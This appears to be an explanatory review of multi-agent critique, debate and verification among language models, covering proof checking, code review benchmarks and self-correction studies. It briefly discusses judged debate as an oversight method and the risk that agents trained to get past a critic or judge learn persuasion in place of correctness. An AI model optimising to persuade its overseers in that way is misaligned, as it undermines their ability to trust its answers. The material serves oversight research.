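# How criticism between AI agents improves reliability, and when it fails to

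## What multi-agent critique is and how it is measured

In multi-agent critique, several agents check, criticise and revise one another's work before the system gives an answer. An agent is one run of a language model with its own instructions and its own context (the text it has to work from). Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two agents may be the same model. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe a system for proving theorems in which OpenAI's GPT-5 both writes and checks the proofs, under differently worded instructions. The method in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) separates the agents even less, only opening a fresh session for the review.

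The approach is now best established in mathematics. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several recent systems that repeat a cycle of proof generation, critique and revision. One of them, Aletheia, uses a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think as generator, verifier and reviser. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet released. A verify-and-refine pipeline using models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. Results like these show that the full process beats a single attempt, but not which part of it produces the gain, since the process also makes many more attempts.

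### Roles and arrangements

The generator, also called the solver, proposer or prover, produces the answer. A critic looks for faults in the answer and describes them in words. A verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and it may be an ordinary computer program instead of a model. A judge, human or model, decides after reading the answer and any criticism. One agent can hold two of these roles, and a short prompt is enough to assign them. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the critic is told in a few lines to point out flaws, missing constraints or alternative reasoning, then write an improved answer.

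An invented problem shows how the roles fit together. A tank holds 240 litres of water. One pump removes a quarter of the water, and a second pump then removes a third of what is left. How much remains? The generator writes that a quarter of 240 is 60, a third of 240 is 80, and 240 − 60 − 80 leaves 100 litres. The second step mistakenly takes a third of the full tank instead of a third of the remaining 180 litres, which would leave the correct answer of 120 litres.

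In cross-verification, another agent receives the question and the solution and returns a verdict. If it rejects the 100 litres, the system can draw new solutions from the generator until one passes, which is called rejection sampling. The system never gives the generator the reason for a rejection. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of another model in its family (models from one developer with a shared design and training lineage), and those of a model from a different family.

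In iterative refinement, the generator revises its answer in response to the criticism, and the critic reviews the new version. For example, when the critic writes that step two should use 180 litres, the generator recalculates and gets 120. In Le Duc and Liberti's loop, the verifier either accepts a proof or returns the position of the fault and the evidence for it. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or after a set number of iterations. The prover then translates an accepted proof into the formal language Lean, a person confirms that the formal statement matches the original theorem, and a program tests every inference. Few subjects outside mathematics and programming offer a check of that kind. Even within mathematics, systems such as Danus and Ansatz accept intermediate claims on a language model's review, a practice that *Turing Agent* distinguishes from formal checking.

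An adversarial role is an instruction or reward that makes an agent argue against the answer, however messages are routed. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs a prover that commits to an answer with a verifier whose only job is to doubt it. The system treats answers that survive unchanged as high-confidence and abstains on the rest. Such a verifier can find a real fault in the wrong answer of 100 litres. But under a cruder instruction to object every time, a verifier will also object to the correct answer of 120 litres, perhaps by falsely claiming that both fractions should apply to the full tank. To limit such false objections, the "auditor" in *The Confident Liar* (2026) must support each challenge with evidence, while Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, leave their critic free to agree.

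### Two meanings of "debate"

Much of this research is called debate, a term that covers two traditions with different aims. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates debate for answer generation from debate for oversight. In the first, which can be called "peer debate", models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output. In the second, which can be called "judged debate", a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers it might be unable to check alone.

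Peer debate goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their procedure, which they ran mostly with three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was simple:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. The system copies the other agents' responses into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer that uses them as additional information.
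3. Each agent writes a new answer, and the system repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answer on which the agents have converged becomes the final one. Later versions usually take a majority vote at this point.

One example from Du and colleagues concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra mistake and got 225 gems, while the other correctly got 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake about the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached 595 after another exchange. The prompt at each stage asked for an updated answer, not for a list of faults, so any criticism was a by-product of the request to revise. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

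On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67.0%, a majority vote among agents 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On a hundred grade-school word problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%. Debate's lead over voting is large in arithmetic, but its four-point lead on the word problems is small given an uncertainty of roughly four points on each score. Debate also requires more solutions than voting. Three agents that answer and then revise once write six solutions, while a vote among three agents needs three, and Du and colleagues reported no correction for this difference. They also reported that debates sometimes settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

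Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate, an older method, in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to mark directly. Two agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by playing this zero-sum game against copies of themselves, and once trained, the system can answer without a debate. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the tank example, a judge who could not work the whole problem might still settle the one point in dispute, which is how much water was left when the second pump started.

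Studies of peer debate measure how often the group's final answer is right. Studies of judged debate measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict, usually in comparison with consultancy, in which one agent argues for its answer unopposed. Judged debate can therefore succeed even if no agent changes its answer. Some designs combine the two. *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) describes an early one in which agents argue tit for tat while a judge manages the exchange, intended to counter a lone model's tendency to stop producing new ideas once it is confident. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work together to isolate the crux of their disagreement before a non-expert model judged. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

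### What it takes to say that critique worked

Outperforming a single agent is too easy a test for multi-agent critique, because a model can improve substantially without any criticism. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called self-consistency, which asks one model the same question many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, and returns the most frequent final answer. The idea is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while errors lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems.

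As an invented example, suppose nine attempts at the tank problem give 120 five times, 100 three times and 90 once. The vote returns 120, which is correct, so a critic would have added nothing. If five of the nine attempts instead make the same mistake and give 100, the vote fails and a critic could help. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Wang and colleagues note that open-ended text would require some measure of whether two answers agree. Essays, research plans and most legal advice therefore lack this simple baseline.

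A fair comparison also needs a matched budget, in which every method gets the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, across 23 small models. On GSM8K a single agent averaged 87.9%, debate 91.2% and the nine-way vote 91.0%. Without the vote's result, a reader would have credited debate with the whole improvement. The match still favored debate. The two methods wrote about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), because every agent reread its peers' work each round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) counts that reading against the budget, since it uses up tokens that self-consistency leaves free for reasoning. No single unit of computation is correct for every purpose, because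 someone paying by the token and someone waiting for a reply could rank the same two methods differently.

A net score can also hide how many answers discussion corrected and how many it spoiled. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides any gain over voting into three parts. It adds the cases where the vote was wrong but discussion recovered a right answer that some agent already had to the cases where discussion produced a right answer that no agent had at first. It then subtracts the cases where the vote was right and discussion spoiled it. In an invented set of 100 questions, the vote gets 70 right, and a minority holds the right answer on 12 of the others. Discussion recovers 6 of those 12, finds 2 answers that no agent had, and spoils 5 of the 70, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. A user might reasonably want a different procedure after learning that discussion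 had overturned one in fourteen of the vote's correct answers.

A checker can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or by objecting to or rejecting a right one (a false alarm). Lu and colleagues define the rates separately, as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. Both rates matter because a verifier can avoid false alarms by accepting every answer, or false acceptances by rejecting every answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

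The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on those rates. In an invented example, if the generator gets 70 of 100 answers right, the verifier passes about 59 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 85% of what it accepts is correct. Lu and colleagues call the difference between that share and the generator's own accuracy the verifier gain, which here is about 15 points. If the generator gets only 30 right and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the verifier passes about 25 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The gain rises to over 20 points, but only about half of the accepted answers are correct.

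The two errors also have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues point out that when verdicts serve as training rewards, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward. False alarms matter more in iterative refinement, because they can lead the generator to change an answer that was already correct. With rejection sampling, a false alarm may only require another attempt.

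### The arguments and the points in dispute

Critique should make answers more reliable for three reasons. First, different agents make different mistakes, so one can catch what another has missed. Second, when reasoning is set out in steps, a critic can check each step, and a false step is often easier to recognise than a false conclusion. Third, an agent that expects criticism, or is rewarded in training for withstanding it, will aim for answers that can withstand it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) gives a similar list of conditions under which debate is most effective: diverse agents, critiques grounded in explicit steps or facts, and judges who reward reasoning they can verify.

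Sceptics think most of the measured gain comes from voting and extra computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) supports this view with results in which debate beat voting only slightly on average.

The two sides disagree on five points. The first is whether agents' errors are independent. A checker with the same blind spot as the generator will miss the mistake, and models trained on similar text may share many blind spots. The second is whether reading other agents' arguments adds anything to counting their first answers. The third is whether repair succeeds, since repeated revision could lead a group away from a correct answer as easily as towards one. The fourth is whether the judge can tell a sound objection from a spurious one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges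 but had mixed effects on weaker models in the same role. The fifth is the effect of training. An agent that learns to get past a critic or a judge may learn to be right or to be persuasive, and Jiang and colleagues regard the pull towards persuasion as a basic tension in judged debate.

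## The case that different agents catch different errors

A mistake reaches the final answer only if every agent that checks the work misses it. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 100 mistakes. A second reviewer who also finds 60, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, should find 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. A second reviewer who misses the same 40 adds nothing. Two reviewers who find shares *a* and *b* of the mistakes together find *a* + *b* − *ab* if their misses are unrelated. They find less if they tend to miss the same mistakes, and more if each tends to catch what the other misses.

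The best second reviewer is the one who finds the most mistakes that the first missed, even if another reviewer would find more overall. If the first reviewer finds 60 of 100 mistakes, a second who finds only 30, but 25 of them among the 40 that were missed, leaves 15. On this view, a second look by the author helps least, because whatever led the author into the mistake is likely to hide it again. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes CrossAudit, a system built on that premise, which will not run if its settings name the same vendor for the writing and auditing models.

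An agent might overlook a mistake in its own text because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake, in which case only a different model can help. But it might also have the knowledge and fail to apply it to its own text, and then a second copy of the same model would be enough.

### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a way to tell these explanations apart. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled with its author's role. Tsui took a question and put the same wrong answer, word for word, either in the model's own turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes. The model added nothing after "The answer is 3" when that sentence was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the sentence was in the user's message.

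The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school word problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 solutions containing actual errors made by language models. To measure the blind spot, Tsui divided a model's accuracy when the error was its own by its accuracy when the error was the user's, then subtracted the result from one. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own turn (invented numbers), its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 models whose weights anyone can download was 64.5%. The models often failed to correct their own errors even when they had the knowledge to do so.

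Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer, within the model's own turn, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% and more than doubled accuracy. In a 2026 revision, Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. The examples that teach ordinary chat models to follow instructions are mostly polished answers, and the median example contains no word that marks a change of mind, such as "wait", "however" or "hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76.0% on a mathematical test, even though almost none of the examples involved mathematics.

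Tsui also found that the internal states of two small models differed consistently depending on whether an error was their own or the user's. Subtracting that difference while a model processed its own error made it correct the error more often. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the internal state along that difference, so it must work in some other way.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the role label itself. The researchers planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's private reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. They then repeated the test with the same step presented again, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best of these labels raised the rate at which the agent named and rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points.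 Repeating the step inside the agent's own reasoning barely helped. General warnings did not help either. One model rejected the false step 16.7% of the time when simply asked to audit, but 3.3% of the time when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly reports that models rated their own output more favorably than identical output credited to another model.

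Both accounts suggest that critique between agents could work even if all the agents are the same model, because the checker receives the text as someone else's message instead of its own. But the instructions have to leave the checker free to doubt the text. Chen and colleagues found that a model adopted a false claim from its memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time after one sentence telling it to treat the memory as true.

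The blind spot may matter less than these results suggest, for three reasons. First, Chen and colleagues counted explicit objections, but the accuracy of final answers barely changed, since the models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong step. Second, Tsui's 64.5% comes from errors the experimenter inserted. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made themselves, labelled as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower limit on how often a model overlooks an error it could have recognised, but it also means that relabelling left about nine in ten natural errors uncorrected. Third, reasoning models, the type now in general use for hard problems, showed little or no blind spot.

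A new session did little to improve a more recent model's reviews either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's reviews in the conversation that had produced the work with its reviews in a new session. The new session scored only 1.5 points higher, well within chance, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct. *Cross-Context Review*, an earlier report on much of the same data, had found a clearer advantage, but Song has since excluded one run of uncertain origin. If separating the author from the checker is not enough, the case that different agents catch different errors has to rest on differences between models.

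### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested those differences on 37 open models from seven families, using nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to common sense and graduate-level science. Each model solved problems and judged both its own solutions and those of other models. They compared the pairings of generator and verifier by verifier gain, which is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the generator's answers as a whole.

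An invented example shows why they preferred this measure to the verifier's own accuracy. A generator gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 63. If it also accepts 30% of the 30 wrong answers, it lets through 9, so 63 of the 72 accepted answers are right. That is a precision of 87.5%, a gain of 17.5 points over the generator's 70%. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, it lets through 21, and precision falls to 75%, a gain of only 5 points. Although this verifier still judges 72 of the 100 answers correctly, it is hardly worth running.

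Lu and colleagues found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept a wrong answer from itself or from another model in its family. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifier gain, the predicted improvement in accuracy from checking answers, was smallest when models checked themselves, larger within a family and largest across families. When Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling on 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem, the actual improvement in accuracy closely followed the verifier gain.

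The developer's name is only a rough guide to how different two models are, so Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Among pairs from different families, the more alike the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted and the smaller the gain from verification.

The strongest families in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already checked it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If so, another pass by the same model can find only errors that its earlier checks missed. Consistent with this, training Qwen models for reasoning made them better at solving problems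 and at checking other families' work, but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

Some of this contrast may only reflect how accurate the generators are. If a generator is right 95% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add at most five percentage points. A strong model that checks itself always has this little room to improve, while the cross-family average also includes its verdicts on much weaker models. The rise in false acceptances is better evidence, because that rate counts only wrong answers. But a strong model's wrong answers will tend to come from the hardest questions, where any checker would struggle.

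Verification also helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles and least on factual recall, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A different model helps with recall only if it knows a fact that the first one lacks. The largest of the 37 models had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and newer systems have overtaken all of them. The study's results suggest that stronger models should have more to gain from outside checkers, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether the trend continues.

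### Two models reading the same code

Code review offers evidence from more recent models, and hidden tests and later bug fixes show what a reviewer should have found. Song's main experiment is the most direct test of whether adding a review by a different model finds more errors than having the same model review twice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In a new session, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude together found 64, or 42.7%.

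The result supports the argument, but less than it first appears to. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, together they should have found about 96 errors, so they must share some blind spots. On the pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4, the better reviewer, found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A user could have had most of the benefit by asking GPT-5.4 twice. A smaller outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

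The measurement may also have undercounted Claude's correct findings, because the program that matched findings to errors looked for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. Song also notes that the headline pairing is among the higher-scoring combinations of runs. The clearest sign of different blind spots is how scores varied with the type of material. Claude scored highest on code, but every outside reviewer, even the weakest, scored above every version of Claude on tutorials.

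Dong's results show that a difference in how strictly auditors block code can easily be mistaken for a difference in their ability to find errors. The auditors reviewed short Python functions by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. CrossAudit's usual auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, blocked 30.0% of these functions in at least one of eight readings. A stronger model from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku, blocked 26.4 percentage points fewer. This gap is weaker support for the rule against auditors from the same vendor than it appears, because the Anthropic model also blocked far less correct code, 3.3% compared with 16.0%. When Dong counted every finding instead of only those graded serious enough to block, the Anthropic model objected to more of the faulty functions, 59.1% compared with 34.5% for the OpenAI model. The two models also ran with different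 sampling settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the vendor.

Repeated readings catch more faults even when the model stays the same. A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the faulty functions on average, and the eighth reading still added about two percentage points. Pooling twenty readings from what Dong counts as three model families raised coverage to 48.2%, but the share of correct functions that at least one reading flagged also rose, to 36.0%. For 44 of the 57 faulty functions that none of these families flagged, two model raters judged that the written specification never settled what the hidden test required, so a new reviewer could only guess.

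A fairer test of variety holds the number of reviews fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 changes to open-source software, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 57.3% of the bugs within its first five comments. Merging three of its own reviews raised that to 60.8%, while merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. The single agent found about 63% when told to be more comprehensive, for a quarter of the price of three merged reviews. The merging may have hidden some of the benefit of variety, since another agent condensed the three reviews into one list and could have dropped a bug that appeared in only one of them.

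*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) avoided that problem by keeping every finding from both models, and still found no benefit. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the score, because the second model raised false alarms and found few new bugs. In 19 of 150 samples, none of the five models tested found anything.

A larger study suggests why. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the original code, and the best run found 20.8% of the bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but the mix of bug types differed from the maintainers' fixes and was similar across models. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers'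 fixes. Failures to handle a type of input the code was supposed to support made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

The overlap extended to individual bugs. If GPT-5.6 Luna found a bug in all nine of its runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it. If Luna never found it, the chance was 5%. A bug that is hard for one of these models is therefore usually hard for the others. Paina and colleagues also found that five runs of a single model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of the bugs, compared with 15.9% for an average run. The five runs differed only through the model's randomness, yet together they found more bugs than any single run of any model.

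Agents can also fail together because they trust the same misleading text, and different training does little to prevent this. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do.

### People and programs as the other reviewer

Pairing a language model with something less like itself adds the most. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs alone and 82.1% when combined with human reviewers. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the other half, so their score is 50% by design and doesn't measure how good people are at review. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The benchmark leaves out bugs that no person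 ever noticed, so it probably understates what the agent would add in practice.

People were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were relatively better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Paina and colleagues found that the bugs maintainers fixed were more likely to appear only in a particular environment or when someone looked at the program's output. The agents mostly read the code, which doesn't provide all the information a person gets from using the software.

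People have an even greater advantage when the question is whether something should exist at all. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. In 78% of cases where people and AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. Three AI review products then tried to reproduce 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The products found largely different ones, with only three found by all of them, which fits the argument that different agents catch different errors. Yet together they found just 6.9% of the concerns. Different reviewers can still all lack what the task requires, which here was often knowledge of the project.

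Broader review coverage helps a software team only when developers act on the comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI comments concerned improvements or defects, while people also discussed testing, asked how the code worked and passed on knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those from AI agents. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, since a developer may reject a correct suggestion as not worth the trouble.

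An ordinary program can also be the second reviewer, but it misses any error that nobody wrote a rule for. Dong tested this on reports of scientific results. A program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The language model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out from the code what the result should have been, although two of its calculations were wrong.

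On tables of scientific data, a program written from the documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items and the language model flagged 65. The model noticed columns that had been swapped or that mixed different units, which took some understanding of what the numbers meant. It missed every case of duplicated rows, which the program could find by comparing rows. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated. Song's two language models together caught about 11 fewer errors than the same calculation predicts for them.

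## The case that written-out reasoning can be attacked

A reviewer who receives only an answer can accept it or solve the problem again. If the answer comes with its reasoning, the reviewer can also look for a false step, and one false step may invalidate the whole argument. Checking a step often takes much less work than solving the problem, and the second case for critique rests on this difference.

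Suppose someone asks an agent whether 2,047 is prime, and the agent replies only that it is. A critic who doubts this has to test the number from scratch. Now suppose the agent also writes out its reasoning. If 2,047 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than 45, because 46 × 46 is 2,116. The agent therefore divides 2,047 by each of the 14 primes up to 45 and lists the remainders, wrongly giving 1 for 23. A critic who notices that line can refute it with one multiplication, 23 × 89 = 2,047. Anyone can confirm the objection without checking the other 13 lines.

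This objection also settles the question because it gives the factors. More often, refuting a step only removes the support for an answer, which may still be right. Accepting a proof also takes more work than refuting it, because a verifier has to check every line and, in this case, confirm that the list of primes is complete. If the agent had left out 23, every line would be true but the conclusion would be false.

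The larger the work, the more checking a debate can spare the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the generator responds by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes the step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version is running, not the whole program. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges can reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. But this works only if the critic knows, each time, which half contains the mistake.

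### Writing down suspicions before testing them

A checker given written-out steps to attack may still look only for reasons to approve them. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that act on a user's behalf. If a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the guests, the agent might confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. Every check the agent made would then support the wrong payment.

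The BlackSwan method interrupts the agent before any action that would change something, such as a payment. The model first states what the action should achieve, then lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong, without looking anything up. It then tests each suspicion with read-only commands. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent drafts a new action. One model does all of this, so any benefit must come from the procedure and not from differences between models.

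Oh and colleagues separated two parts of the procedure in an experiment on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They varied whether the checker asked how an action could be wrong or what had to be true for it to be right. They also varied whether the checker wrote its points down before testing them or formed them as it went. The model was Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning turned off, and each score is the share of tasks it completed.

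| | Points written down first | Points formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Checker tries to refute the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Checker tries to confirm the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Trying to refute the action rather than confirm it added 5.6 points when the checker had a written list, but only 0.1 points without one. Writing the list first added 8.9 points for refutation and 3.4 for confirmation. Oh and colleagues think a checker that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to choose ones that look easy to resolve. A fixed list prevents this because the checker must judge every item.

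The agent also receives the list as a user message, and Tsui's experiments suggest that a model is more likely to question text presented that way. This could explain part of the benefit of writing the list first, but probably not the advantage of refutation over confirmation when both begin with a list. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for the four scores, and the full method's score in their main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs.

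The main experiment found a larger difference. With extended reasoning turned on, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of the same tasks, while the best result for ACCORD, an earlier method that seeks to confirm actions, was 69.8%. This result is harder to interpret because the methods differ in more than whether they try to confirm or refute an action. For example, BlackSwan allowed up to 50 read-only tests per check, while the researchers' own version of ACCORD allowed five rounds of observation. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked. Such a high rate would be a serious problem if each rejection ended the task, but a rejection only leads to another draft, and after three redrafts the latest version runs regardless. The checks also require extra computation. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4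 times the cost.

The most common failure, with or without checks, was a required change that the agent never made. A critic that reviews proposed actions cannot catch an action the agent never proposes. BlackSwan partly addresses this by asking, before the agent declares the task finished, which parts of the user's request remain undone. It left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. The critic can find these omissions because it can compare the work with the user's request. Without a separate record of what the work should include, a critic has to work out for itself what is missing, as it would if the proof about 2,047 had skipped 23.

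### Checking proofs one step at a time

Mathematical proofs should suit this kind of criticism especially well, because every step is supposed to be on the page. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested it on 21 proofs that AI systems had written for the FirstProof questions. Experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun's agent split each proof into single deductions and tried to write out each one in more detail. It had to record which statements came from the proof itself, which came from outside sources and which were routine. The agent accepted a proof only if it could justify every step. It had to identify a specific error, such as a misapplied theorem, to call a step flawed, but it also rejected a proof if the agent itself stopped making progress.

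The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones, so it got 18 of 21 right. Models that judged each proof as a whole averaged 15 to 16. A simpler method that checked the proof one sentence at a time, without Sun's rules about sources, also got 18 right, so most of the improvement seems to come from checking small pieces. The simpler method accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones, which is too small a difference from the agent's results to show which method is better.

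All three of the agent's false alarms involved assumptions that the proofs left unstated. Two of the proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but specialists in the field take them to be positive. A critic that requires every assumption to be stated will tend to reject work that relies on what experts take for granted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when given a single instruction to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training included public discussion of the FirstProof problems. If it did not, a strong model that looks for flaws in the whole proof may do as well as one that checks each step separately.

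An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, also tried to make the generator write proofs that are easier to attack. They had found that models often wrote "clearly" at the hardest point of a proof while explaining routine steps at length. In their system, also called QED, the generator has to mark each difficult original step and write it out in full. The verifier then looks for vague language in the marked steps and for difficult steps the generator did not mark. When the researchers removed this requirement on two probability problems, the generator proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half.

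QED's verifier compares the statement the generator proved with the original problem, word by word, before it examines individual steps. This guards against a correct proof of an easier theorem, which checking the steps alone would not catch. The verifier also checks that each cited theorem exists and that its conditions hold. It receives the problem and the finished proof but not the generator's earlier reasoning.

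In tests on 18 research projects, a verifier using GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. GPT-5.5 had also written the candidates, so this result did not depend on using a different model as the checker. It is good evidence that false acceptances were rare, but the sample is small. If one in six of the proofs such a verifier accepts were wrong, 17 correct ones in a row would still occur nearly 5% of the time. Some of the 17 probably also came from the same project, since QED fully solved only five projects.

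An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected candidates, so it is unknown how often the verifier rejected sound proofs. To illustrate with invented numbers, if three of those candidates were sound, the verifier rejected 3 of 20 sound proofs, or 15%. If 51 were sound, it rejected 51 of 68, or 75%. In both cases, all 17 accepted proofs would be correct. QED's successful projects cost between about $50 and $1,000 each, and a user who can afford more attempts might tolerate many rejections of sound proofs in return for correct ones. But the verifier might also have rejected a correct solution to one of the projects that QED appeared not to solve.

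### Errors that models correct silently

When a model writes out its reasoning at length, a critic has more to examine, but the model's answer does not always depend on that reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. In one example, the false step 3 + 4 = 6 led the model to $20 at the end of its reasoning, but it then gave the correct answer, $18.

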